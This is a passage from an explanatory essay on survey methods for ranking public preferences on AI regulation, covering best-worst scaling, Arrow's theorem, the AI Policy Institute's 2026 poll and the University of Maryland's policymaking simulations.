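A larger sample would narrow the intervals, but respondents still wouldn't have to choose between policies. Fathom tried to make its respondents weigh drawbacks. They first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, and 90% called children's safety "very important". They then rated some of the principles again with a drawback included, such as accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies". Even then, 87% rated accountability as important to some degree. But respondents still judged each principle separately, so they could accept every drawback.

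In April 2025, researchers asked 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States to choose the three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. Each country's sample matched its adult population up to the age of 70 on age, gender, education and region. The results are in *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values.

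Human rights ranked first in all six countries. Economic well-being ranked above national security in four of them and below it in Denmark and the Netherlands. Religious beliefs and local traditions ranked last overall, though more people chose them in Brazil, South Africa and the United States than elsewhere. Technological innovation did well in Japan, South Africa and the United States, and the environment did well in Brazil.

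First place in six countries is a more reliable result than a narrow lead in one. But AlgoSoc asked respondents to choose among things to protect rather than rules. Two people who both put human rights first might want different laws, one a right to override automated decisions and the other a ban on some uses of AI. Some options were also broader than others. Human rights include freedom of religion, so a religious respondent could reasonably choose human rights and leave out freedom of religion. AlgoSoc went back to rating questions when it asked about rules. People in all six countries tended to want governments to decide when AI is safe, and they wanted regulation only for high-risk systems.

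Anthropic (2026) came closer to ranking rules. The company, which develops the Claude models, had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents could choose three answers to a question about what should happen to ensure that companies develop AI in humanity's interest. Legal liability for AI companies came first with 47%, followed by putting safety ahead of growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slowing development for safety (27%).

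The sample is large enough that even the two-point gap between watchdogs and a slowdown is unlikely to be due to chance. Among 300 people, the three-point lead of liability over safety could easily be noise, because its margin of error could be more than ten points. The large sample doesn't reduce the other sources of error. Anthropic, one of the companies that respondents wanted to hold liable, decided what went on the list, and YouGov drew the respondents from its online panel.

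The way the list divides up policies affects their scores, and a larger sample would not correct this. "Safety over growth" is a general attitude, and slowing development is one way to act on it. A cautious respondent might use two of their three choices on both, or choose only one and so lower the other's ranking. If Anthropic had merged the two, the combined option might have beaten liability. Liability might also have scored lower if it had been split into separate rules for developers and for the businesses that use their models, with both rules falling below 47%.

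A longer list also lowers the typical score. In another question, Anthropic's respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases. Random picks would give each hope 18%, so 48% is very high. For fears, respondents could flag as many of 20 harms as they liked, and 64% were worried about job losses. Anthropic warns readers not to compare the two sets of numbers. The 27% who put slowing development in their top three and the 38% who supported a slowdown in Short and Casper's survey aren't comparable either, because someone can support a slowdown and still prefer three other measures.

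Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked people to pick the five most important of twelve values for AI systems, such as privacy, fairness and safety. They first tested their explanations of the values in four pilot studies. They replaced "non-maleficence", which pilot respondents did not understand well, with "safety", and dropped "trust" because it overlapped with transparency and accountability. The main survey covered 743 people representative of the US population, 755 online workers who do small paid tasks, and 175 people who build AI systems. The representative sample put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance, and the builders more often chose fairness.

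The researchers then asked about particular systems, including one that helps a clinic predict disease and one that recommends films, and about conflicts between values. For example, a developer may need more sensitive data to make a system accurate, but using it reduces privacy. People disagreed most about whether to favour fairness or performance. Neither a general choice of five values nor a list of favourite AI rules would settle such cases.

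A top-three or top-five question also leaves out much of what people think. In a top-three question, for example, a first choice counts the same as a third, and a rule that everyone ranks fourth scores zero, the same as one that everyone ranks last.

### Full rankings

Researchers can keep this information by asking each person to put the whole list in order. This is fairly easy with five rules, but 18 rules have about 6.4 quadrillion possible orders, and even an efficient sorter who compares two at a time may need at least 53 comparisons to find the right order. In practice, respondents scan the list, place a few favourites and a few they dislike, and fill the middle with less thought. An analyst who averages the positions gives these less careful placements the same weight as the considered choices at the top.

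A full ranking, like paired choices, doesn't show whether people want any of the rules, so a policy survey should still ask them to rate each one.

### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, respondents see a few rules at a time, usually four or five, and pick the most important and the least important. They repeat this with other sets until every rule has appeared several times alongside different rules. With a set of four, the two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs. For example, if someone picks the off-switch rule as most important and the label rule as least important, the off-switch rule ranks above the other three, and the remaining two rank above the label rule.

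The simplest score for a rule is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen best} - \text{times chosen worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

The score runs from +1, for a rule that people choose as best whenever they see it, to −1, for one they always choose as worst. In this invented example, 200 people judge five AI rules. Each person sees five sets of four rules, with a different rule missing from each set. That makes 1,000 sets, and each rule appears in 800 of them.

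| Rule (invented data) | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Times shown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required review before release | 220 | 40 | 800 | +0.225 |
| Guaranteed off switch | 290 | 150 | 800 | +0.175 |
| AI must never deceive users | 200 | 120 | 800 | +0.100 |
| Labels on AI-made content | 90 | 250 | 800 | −0.200 |
| Pause on more powerful systems | 200 | 440 | 800 | −0.300 |

For required review, the calculation is (220 − 40) / 800 = 0.225. People chose the off switch as best more often than required review, but they also chose it as worst more often, so it ranks second. They chose the pause as best as often as the rule against deception, but the pause ranks last because they chose it as worst much more often. Few people chose labels as best, but labels still rank above the pause. If people had chosen only the best policy, the off switch would have ranked first and labels last.

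Review leads the switch by only 0.05. The margin of error on that difference would be at least 0.06 even if all 800 appearances of each rule were independent, which they are not, because each person judged the same rule four times. An analyst should therefore resample whole respondents, as with the ratings, and would probably report the two rules as tied.

The method's main attraction is that respondents cannot call every rule important. Someone who would agree with all five statements in a rating question still has to choose one best and one worst rule in each set, and so has no more influence than anyone else. If the rules appear in random order, careless respondents who always click the first one do less harm, because their answers add noise without favouring any particular rule.

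The method would suit a list as long as Short and Casper's. If each of their 300 respondents had judged nine sets of four proposals, each person would have seen every proposal twice, and each proposal would have appeared 600 times. Each of the 153 possible pairs could have appeared together about 106 times. Answering nine short questions is less work than giving 18 ratings, though each question takes more thought than a rating.

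Researchers do not appear to have published a best-worst study of AI rules. The most similar study is a survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which asked about values rather than laws and had people choose a top five but not a bottom five.

Researchers who run such a study will need to word the question carefully, because "least important" could mean harmful, useless or merely less urgent than the other three rules. A person who strongly opposes a pause might even call it the most important rule on the screen. Asking which rule people would most and least like the government to adopt avoids this problem. The scores would still show only how the rules compare with each other. When all the rules appear equally often, the scores add up to zero whether the public wants every rule or none, so the researchers would also need to ask whether people support each rule.

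## Choosing between two approaches: the AI Policy Institute poll of June 2026

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between overall approaches to AI, two at a time. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to both no regulation and a temporary ban. Sixty-three percent chose the ban over no regulation, but 21% chose it over standards.

The institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The respondents came from opt-in web panels run through Cint, a marketplace for survey participants. Cint was also the original source of the sample in which Mercer found many careless answers, so that warning is especially relevant here. The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks.

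### Three pairings and one order

The first of the three approaches was no regulation, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity. The second was mandatory standards, called "regulatory guardrails" in the questionnaire, including safeguards against bioweapons and loss of human control. The third was a temporary ban on building systems "more powerful than those currently in existence".

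| Pairing | Winner | Loser | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 19% |

These majorities give a consistent order, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. The smallest lead is 45 points, far more than sampling error could reverse. Earlier in the year, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reported that voters in ten competitive House districts preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 8%, and voters in eight states with competitive Senate races by 81% to 6%. The June figure is therefore not a fluke of one sample, though a repeat by the same pollster can't reveal a bias in the wording.

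The published results don't show how each person combined the three answers, but the totals give minimums for some combinations. At least 44% of respondents must have chosen standards both times, because 78% chose them in one comparison and 66% in the other, which adds up to 144%. At least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards, so the ban was a second choice for most of the people who backed it. The AI Policy Institute interprets their backing for the ban as mainly a rejection of no regulation, and these figures support that interpretation. Some voters did prefer the ban to standards, including 25% of those without a college degree and 13% of graduates.

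### When majorities run in a circle

Majority choices do not always line up so neatly. In the 18th century the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if every member has a perfectly consistent order of preference. Three invented voters are enough to produce this paradox:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
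| Ana | Ban | Standards | No regulation |
| Ben | Standards | No regulation | Ban |
| Carl | No regulation | Ban | Standards |

Ana and Carl prefer the ban to standards. Ana and Ben prefer standards to no regulation. Ben and Carl prefer no regulation to the ban. Every option loses one contest by two votes to one, so the group has no favourite. If the three voted on one pair and then put the winner against the third option, the third option would always win, so whoever set the order of the votes would decide the result. With the June majorities, standards would win whatever the order.

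Carl's order looks odd but is possible. Perhaps he wants no rules at all, but would rather freeze the whole industry than have standards that only the largest companies can afford to meet. A circle can only arise if each of the three options is somebody's last choice, so it needs people who, like Carl, rank standards last. Anyone in the June poll who ranked standards last should have chosen no regulation over standards, and only 8% did, so a circle among these three options is very unlikely. Longer lists offer more chances for one. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and nobody has polled all the pairs on such a list with enough respondents to rule out a circle.

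In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and people may rank them however they like, no method of combining their rankings can always give the group a consistent order and also meet three conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. Second, the group's order of any two options must depend only on how people order those two, whatever they think of a third. Third, no single person may dictate the result.

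Majority voting on pairs meets the three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of an order. Averaging the positions people give each option always produces an order, but it breaks the condition about third options. Suppose three people rank standards first, the ban second and "no regulation" third, and two people rank the ban first, "no regulation" second and standards third. The ban has the best average position, 1.6 against 1.8 for standards, although standards would win a head-to-head vote by three to two. If the pollster removes "no regulation" from the list and everyone's preferences stay the same, standards lead by 1.4 to 1.6.

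Any single public ranking of AI rules can therefore depend on which options are listed and how responses are counted, as well as on what people think. A pollster who publishes a ranking should also publish the results for each pair. An option that beats each of the others, as standards did in June, still has a strong claim to first place, so the theorem doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. The theorem doesn't apply to ratings because they record the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, but averaging ratings assumes that one person's "strongly agree" means as much as another's.

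### The same ban against two rivals

The institute used the same design to ask about local data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Respondents compared three options: allowing data centres in their community with no AI-specific rules, allowing them with guardrails on the AI systems, and allowing no new ones.

| Pairing | Winner | Loser | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
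| No new centres or unregulated centres | No new centres, 57% | Unregulated, 21% | 22% |
| Centres with guardrails or unregulated centres | Guardrails, 73% | Unregulated, 6% | 20% |
| Centres with guardrails or no new centres | Guardrails, 47% | No new centres, 38% | 15% |

The wording of the ban was identical in both pairings, but support for it fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because a voter who ranks regulated centres first, a ban second and unregulated centres third would choose the ban over unregulated centres but not over regulated ones. The drop is also consistent with Arrow's condition that a third option shouldn't affect how two others are ranked, because the two questions compare different pairs.

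Support for a ban depends on the alternative, so neither figure is the true level of support. A town council can usually refuse a building but can't write safety rules for AI models, so its choice is closer to the one that gave 57%. Congress could write those rules, so 38% is the better guide there. The alternative also matters for the ban on more powerful AI. A headline saying that 63% of voters want that ban would be accurate if no other rules were on offer, but badly misleading in a debate over standards.

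It is harder to say which safeguard won people over. The package included safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks and help for workers, such as retraining. The "regulatory guardrails" option for AI in general does not include job protection. Nothing in the package deals with electricity, water or noise, so people who object to data centres on those grounds had no reason to switch.

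The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, claims "majority support" for a data centre with guardrails. Against a ban, that option got 47%, and its nine-point lead has a margin of error of about eight points after accounting for weighting. The release also calls the pattern bipartisan because 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a regulated centre. Those figures come from the pairing that did not include a ban, so voters who wanted no data centre could only pick the option they disliked less or say "not sure". When a ban was available, Democrats split 44% to 44%, while Republicans preferred guardrails by 54% to 29%. Women leaned slightly towards the ban (43% to 40%), and men preferred guardrails by 54% to 33%.

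Other pollsters have found that outright bans get less support when respondents can choose something milder. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, gave American adults four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

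Even within the June poll, support for something like a ban varied widely between questions. 
Most respondents (82%) agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That is a conditional prohibition, yet only 21% chose the ban over standards, so at least 48% of the sample must have both agreed with the statement and preferred standards to the ban. These answers are compatible because the statement covers only AI smarter than humans, while the ban would stop anything more powerful than today's systems. Companies might also be able to demonstrate control long before researchers could prove safety. In addition, respondents who agreed with the statement had no other approach to compare it with.

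### An off switch without a price

Respondents also judged the off switch on its own, in the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Overall, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Agreement was similar among Democrats (88%), independents (86%) and Republicans (83%), but varied more by age. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), it rises from 74% among voters under 35 to 94% among those aged 65 and over. That 20-point gap is well beyond the margin of error of about nine points for comparing the two groups. Still, only 13% of the younger voters disagreed, and another 13% were unsure.

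Respondents were asked whether they agreed with the off-switch statement, and some may have said yes because people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The pairings avoid this bias. The statement also included no details about how the switch would work or what its drawbacks might be. Stopping a widely used model would also stop the services that businesses and hospitals have built on it, and companies might have to delay a release until they could make the switch reliable. The 86% who agreed were not asked to weigh these drawbacks.

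That figure might well hold if the question were more demanding. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed them. But most respondents in that poll wanted AI to slow down or stop anyway, so slower development is a poor test of what they would give up. A better question would name a drawback they would mind, such as higher prices or interruptions to a service they use.

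An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, also found support for human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults in that poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same of protecting workers, so control wasn't clearly their first priority. The June poll doesn't show whether people rank control first either, because the institute never asked them to choose between the off switch and another rule.

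### The sponsor and the missing objections

The AI Policy Institute describes itself as an independent research organisation. Its founder and executive director, Daniel Colson, also founded and runs the AI Policy Network, a non-profit that lobbies on AI. The institute was more open about its aims in a fundraising appeal, *Help us Advocate for Regulating AI*, where it called itself a "research and advocacy think tank" that seeks to reduce extreme risks through targeted regulation. The option that won the June poll is therefore close to the policy its sponsor wants. But the institute publishes every question and result, so readers can check its claims.

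One of those claims is that the central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". This is wrong for the three central pairings. The AI Policy Institute questionnaire describes the approaches without mentioning red tape, compliance costs or slower innovation. It lists two frightening things the standards option would prevent, but no benefits for the option of no regulation.

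*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, makes a similar complaint about a different AI poll. It objects to a question that seemed to offer a choice between helping workers and enriching corporations, and argues that the predictable answer reveals nothing about what people want from AI policy. That conclusion would be too strong for the June poll, where the same "no regulation" option attracted 8% when paired with standards and 17% when paired with a ban, so respondents were evidently reading the alternatives. But the complaint is a good reason not to take the 70-point lead of standards over no regulation at face value.

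Some of the institute's other questions did give a reason for lighter rules, and the lead for stricter rules was smaller there, though clear majorities still chose them. When respondents read that officials wanted to help American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors, 19% chose that approach and 69% chose safety review. Given the argument that companies understand the technology best, 24% chose company-led standards and 62% chose government-led ones. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar split, with 59% for strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% for minimal regulation "to promote innovation". All these lighter options were also milder than having no regulation, so the missing arguments can't explain the whole difference.

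An earlier poll by the same sponsor gives a better idea of how a real campaign might affect support. In September 2024 the AI Policy Institute worked with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, to write questions about SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the developers of large models. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it after reading a short account of the arguments on each side. When asked whose arguments they agreed with more, 54% sided with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When the pollsters named politicians, newspapers and companies on both sides, the split was 48% to 33%. The later questions asked which side people agreed with, not whether they supported the bill, so the drop in the lead from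 37 points to 15 doesn't measure persuasion alone. It does suggest that support for AI rules is softer than a single question makes it look.

If the order of the options had any effect, it worked against the sponsor. As printed, standards and required review each come second in every pairing that includes them, so careless respondents who click the first answer would have lowered support for both.

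### Eight questions about oversight

The institute also compares eight questions about overseeing advanced AI and reports that support for oversight runs from 59% to 78%.

| Question | For oversight | Alternative or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
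| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

As the sponsor says, oversight won by at least five to two every time, so it is hard to attribute the majority to one loaded question. The 65% to 22% result for required review is particularly useful because the two options differ mainly in whether companies may refuse review.

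The range shows less about the effect of wording than the institute suggests. The eight questions describe different policies, so the 19-point gap between the top and bottom combines the effects of wording and policy. To separate them, a pollster would ask each random half of the sample a differently worded question about the same rule. The institute mentions such split-sample experiments in its methodology, but at least 1,005 people answered every policy question in its published tables. They all saw all eight questions, so earlier answers could have affected later ones.

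Standards may also have done best because of how the question was worded. In it, companies "would be mandated" to adopt standards, without specifying by whom, while the other seven questions all mention the government or its officials. People who want rules but distrust the government could easily accept standards and hesitate over the rest.

Younger voters' answers fit this explanation. Those under 35 preferred standards to no regulation by 75% to 8%, almost the same as everyone else. Yet only 50% of them chose required government review over voluntary review, compared with 74% of voters aged 65 and over. They were also less likely than the older group to support the bill on safety tests (46% compared with 83%) and formal review (44% compared with 74%). Younger voters may distrust government more, or they may be more swayed by arguments against regulation, which the questions on the bill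 and on formal review included. Careless answers could also explain part of the gap.

The age gap weakens the sponsor's conclusion that "the same majority" backs binding oversight across every age group. Support for the testing bill among voters under 35 has a margin of error of about nine points, so it might be above half, but the poll doesn't show that it is. The institute calls a 32-point gap in concern about AI the widest demographic split in the study, but the gap between the youngest and oldest voters on the testing bill was 37 points.

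The institute's account of party differences also leaves out relevant results. It gives export controls, at 11 points, as the widest partisan gap in the study, but its own figures show two wider ones. 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban over no regulation, a difference of 17 points, and Democrats were 15 points more likely to choose a ban on local data centres over centres with guardrails. The parties agree more closely on the off switch and on standards, differing by five points on each. Both parties want rules, but they differ more over bans.

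### Who should write the rules

One question offered respondents three positions on state AI laws. Half would let states regulate until Congress passes federal legislation, 20% would let them set their own rules without that condition, and 16% would not let them regulate AI at all. This last position drew more support than choosing no regulation over standards (8%) or unregulated data centres over regulated ones (6%), although the institute calls it the "weakest proposal tested". Its question also offered two alternatives rather than one, both favourable to the states.

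The sponsor adds the two larger groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority, "on either an interim or a permanent basis". But the middle group, who would let states act until Congress does, could equally be grouped with those who want an immediate bar on state laws, since they seem to accept that federal law will eventually take over. Those two groups total 66%. Majorities therefore seem to support state rules now and a federal law later.

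Other polls fit that reading, even though their sponsors draw opposite conclusions. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) found 57% against using a defence spending bill to block state AI laws and 19% in favour. In a poll taken the same month for TechNet (2025), a technology industry group, 69% of registered voters called a single national standard important so that start-ups could compete with bigger companies, but the question mentioned no drawbacks. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a more neutral question about who should take the lead on regulating AI. 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, while 33% were not sure. A voter could hold all these views by wanting Congress to take charge but opposing a ban on state laws until it does.

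## Hearing both sides first: the University of Maryland survey of 2025

The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, builds whole surveys around arguments from both sides, whereas the AI Policy Institute attached an argument for lighter rules to a few of its questions. Between 30 July and 7 August 2025, the Maryland group gave 1,202 American adults a briefing on AI and the case for and against new rules, then asked which rules they favoured. Between 74% and 80% backed each of the five civilian proposals, even though a majority also found each of the eleven opposing arguments convincing.

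### How the simulation works

The programme calls this kind of survey a policymaking simulation, because respondents go through some of the steps an elected official would take before a vote. Voice of the People's *What is a Policymaking Simulation?*, from a non-profit that works with the programme, lists a briefing, an evaluation of arguments and a recommendation. The questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds a rating of how acceptable each proposal is. For the first proposal, on testing AI before release, respondents did the following:

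1. They read what AI is, who uses it, what good it might do (such as adding several trillion dollars to the world economy) and what harm it has already done. They then read the proposal. Any new AI program that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, would have to pass tests run by the government or an independent body before general use.
2. They read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation, and rated each one as very or somewhat convincing, or somewhat or very unconvincing.
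3. They read a shorter version of the proposal and scored it from 0 ("not at all acceptable") to 10 ("very acceptable"), with 5 as "just tolerable".
4. They chose whether to favour or oppose it. The printed question has no "not sure" answer, and almost everyone picked a side.

The survey took about 20 minutes. Respondents saw two arguments on each side for three of the other civilian proposals. They saw none for the proposal on audits, so they could draw only on the earlier debate about testing.

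People take the survey alone, without discussing it with each other. Participedia's *Public Consultation Survey* (2023) places the method between an ordinary poll and a citizens' assembly. Members of an assembly meet and deliberate, but assemblies cost more and can take over a year. American researchers have used public consultation surveys since the 1990s.

Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the briefings for accuracy and balance, and checked that the arguments were the strongest in use. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the report on the first round, Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) say they revised the text in response and used a readability test to check that someone with a high-school education could follow it. The Program for Public Consultation also takes advice from senior congressional staff of both parties on its simulations in general.

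### Support in 2025 and 2024

| Proposal | All, 2025 | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Very red states | Very blue states | All, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on deepfakes | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% | 74% | 85% | 83% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 84% |
| Testing before release | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% | 74% | 85% | 81% |
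| Government audits of programs in use | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% | 72% | 83% | 77% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% | 70% | 77% | 72% |

The survey's one military item, a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision, had 74% support, down from 81% in 2024.

The published margin of error is 3.0 points for an even split and falls to about 2.4 points at 79%. The first four proposals are therefore tied, and only disclosure is clearly less popular.

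"Very red" states are the most Republican and "very blue" states the most Democratic, and each group is home to a quarter of the respondents. Republicans were slightly more supportive of testing than Democrats, yet support was 11 points lower in very red states than in very blue ones. Party alone can't explain the gap. A state with 50% Republicans, 30% Democrats and 20% independents would have about 79% support if each group answered as it did nationally, but support in the very red states was 74%. People there must have been less supportive than members of the same party elsewhere. Income may be part of the reason, since 72% of people earning under $30,000 favoured testing, compared with 87% of those earning over $150,000.

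The February 2024 round included 3,610 registered voters. Overall support for each civilian proposal changed by no more than four points between the rounds, but Republican and Democratic support for testing, audits and disclosure moved in opposite directions. Support for testing rose from 76% to 84% among Republicans and fell from 88% to 81% among Democrats. Support for disclosure rose from 67% to 77% among Republicans and fell from 81% to 76% among Democrats.

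In February 2026, under the same president, the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans in favour of testing, so the Democrats were ahead again. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the earlier shift happened because the presidency changed hands and people trust a government run by their own side.

Differences between the samples could also have caused some of the change. The 2024 respondents were registered voters from one supplier's panels, and the 2025 respondents were adults from several others. The two groups of independents look especially different. In 2025, 21% of independents had heard nothing at all about recent developments in AI, compared with 8% in 2024, so their lower support for testing (63%, down from 71%) may be due to who was sampled.

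### What kind of AI the rules covered

The proposed tests would check whether a program follows regulations and professional best practice, protects data, resists hacking and avoids bias, but not whether a model could help with a cyberattack or evade human control. The 79% is therefore good evidence of public opinion on pre-release review of software that screens loan or job applicants, but only indirect evidence of opinion on review of advanced AI.

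The first round, the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had an item closer to advanced AI. In it, 77% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty on large-scale AI programs, including 84% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans. The treaty aimed partly to ensure that human operators could always shut such programs down. But it also included security measures and an international agency with powers of inspection, so the result doesn't measure support for a shutdown mechanism alone. The programme left the treaty out in 2025 and brought it back in 2026, when 77% again supported it.

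Respondents to the 2024 survey also favoured a new federal agency for AI (74%) and a ban on publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent (86%). Congress has since passed a law against publishing such deepfakes, by 409 votes to 2 in the House, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

### Convincing objections to a popular rule

The disclosure proposal would require companies, if the government asks, to summarize the data they used to train an AI program and explain how they got it. Respondents rated four arguments about the proposal.

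| Argument | Side | Convincing, 2025 | Very convincing, 2025 | Convincing, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a program's output will miss some problems | For | 78% | 30% | 79% |
| Disclosure could lead to leaks and expose trade secrets | Against | 59% | 21% | 60% |
| Without access, the government can't tell whether a company gathered data illegally | For | 80% | 36% | 83% |
| Officials should have to persuade a judge before seeing company data | Against | 66% | 24% | 68% |

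The last argument rests on the American constitution's limits on government searches. Two-thirds of respondents found it convincing, and 74% then backed the rule. At least 40% of respondents, more than half of the rule's supporters, must therefore have done both.

These answers are consistent, because respondents judged each argument by itself, and a good reason against a rule can still be weaker than the reasons for it. More people rated the argument about illegal data collection "very convincing" than gave that rating to either objection. The rating scale also had no neutral option, so "somewhat convincing" may often have meant only that a point seemed reasonable.

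Some supporters may have wanted a different rule. The constitutional argument includes an alternative in which a judge decides whether a company must hand over its data, but in the final question respondents could only favour or oppose the original proposal. Someone who wanted disclosure with a judge's approval could have picked either answer, so the survey doesn't show how many of the 74% would accept the rule as written and how many would want that safeguard added.

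The acceptability scores show some of this reluctance. Only 65% scored disclosure above 5, so at least nine points of its 74% support came from people who found it just tolerable or worse. Some opponents also found the rule at least tolerable, since 26% opposed it but only 17% scored it below 5.

### How much the arguments changed

The Maryland researchers asked for each decision only once, after presenting the arguments, so their results don't show what the same people would have answered beforehand. Organisers of deliberative polls usually ask twice. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?* (2021) describes an ideal version in which participants answer a poll, study balanced material, question competing experts, debate as a group and answer the poll again. The difference between the two polls is the estimated effect of being better informed.

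The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) allows a rough comparison, because it appears to have asked its questions without briefings or arguments. It contrasts them with earlier "in-depth" surveys that included both. In the national sample of 2,509 adults, 78% favoured testing, 74% favoured audits, 82% favoured the ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements and 86% favoured labels. The largest difference from 2025 was on labels, where support was six points higher in 2026. Objections about free speech and existing defamation law may have slightly reduced support for labels in the 2025 simulation. Support for testing, which had the longest debate, differed by one point between the two surveys.

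Opinion could have shifted in the six months between the surveys, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than an experiment would. The parties' agreement in 2026 is also less surprising than it looks, because the programme chose proposals that had already won majorities in both.

The ratings of the arguments also suggest that most people decide based on a fairly settled view of regulation, which one more good objection does not change. The share who found it convincing that existing laws already deal with harmful deepfakes rose from 40% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, and the share convinced by the leading argument for labels fell from 90% to 84%. Yet support for the labeling rule fell only from 83% to 80%. The share persuaded that the market will punish companies for harmful AI rose from 49% to 59%, while support for testing fell by about two points.

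Polls that don't brief respondents first also find majority support for regulating AI. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll from April 2025, which the programme cites on its AI page, 58% agreed that the government should regulate AI strictly and 17% disagreed, so 77% of those who took a side were in favour. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. There is little sign that hearing balanced arguments substantially reduced support in the Maryland survey.

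The Maryland survey had no "not sure" option, which affects comparisons with other polls. The AI Policy Institute found 71% for a bill requiring safety tests and 13% against, compared with Maryland's 79% to 20%. Among people who took a side, support was higher in the institute's poll, at about 85% compared with about 80% in Maryland's.

The age pattern is harder to reconcile. Only 46% of voters under 35 supported the institute's testing bill, but 84% of adults aged 18 to 34 favoured testing in the Maryland survey, slightly more than the 80% of those aged 65 and over. Some younger people may have been unsure and leaned towards the rule when they had to choose. They may also care more about software that decides who gets a job or a loan.

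### Typical people, unusually well briefed

The Program for Public Consultation argues that people's answers to ordinary polls are unstable, and that small changes in wording can alter them, because many people lack basic information about an issue and some of what they believe is wrong. Its own results have been steady, but that alone doesn't show that the briefing made the answers more reliable. The wording barely changed between 2024 and 2025, and the figures stayed close in 2026, when respondents apparently had no briefing. The briefing's clearer benefit is that everyone knew what "testing" or "disclosure" meant, and had seen some of the drawbacks, before deciding.

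How well the respondents represent the public depends partly on how they were recruited. The programme's earlier simulations used a panel recruited by phone and mail from a random sample. Its AI surveys used opt-in panels, which in 2025 included Cint, the marketplace that also supplied respondents to the AI Policy Institute. In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, three opt-in samples had about twice the average error of three panels based on random samples.

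The Program for Public Consultation's *Methodology* reports that, in a comparison with samples from other academic studies, including Pew's, the programme's opt-in sample did better than all the other opt-in samples and nearly as well as those based on random selection. The programme also removes people who race through the questions, give the same answer every time, or claim to have won an Olympic gold medal in the past week. These checks deal with careless and dishonest respondents, but they can't make up for the absence of people who would never spend 20 minutes reading about AI regulation. The response rate in 2025 was 7.9%.

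Even a perfectly representative sample stops being typical of the public once its members have read the briefing. The University of Houston's *Deliberative Polling* describes such results as "hypothetical representations" of what opinion might look like if citizens were better informed. A legislator can learn a lot from the Maryland figures about what voters would accept after a fair hearing, but less about how an election campaign would go. Campaigns don't give each side equal space, and voters hear which politicians and companies are behind each argument, which the simulation leaves out.

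### Who picks the arguments

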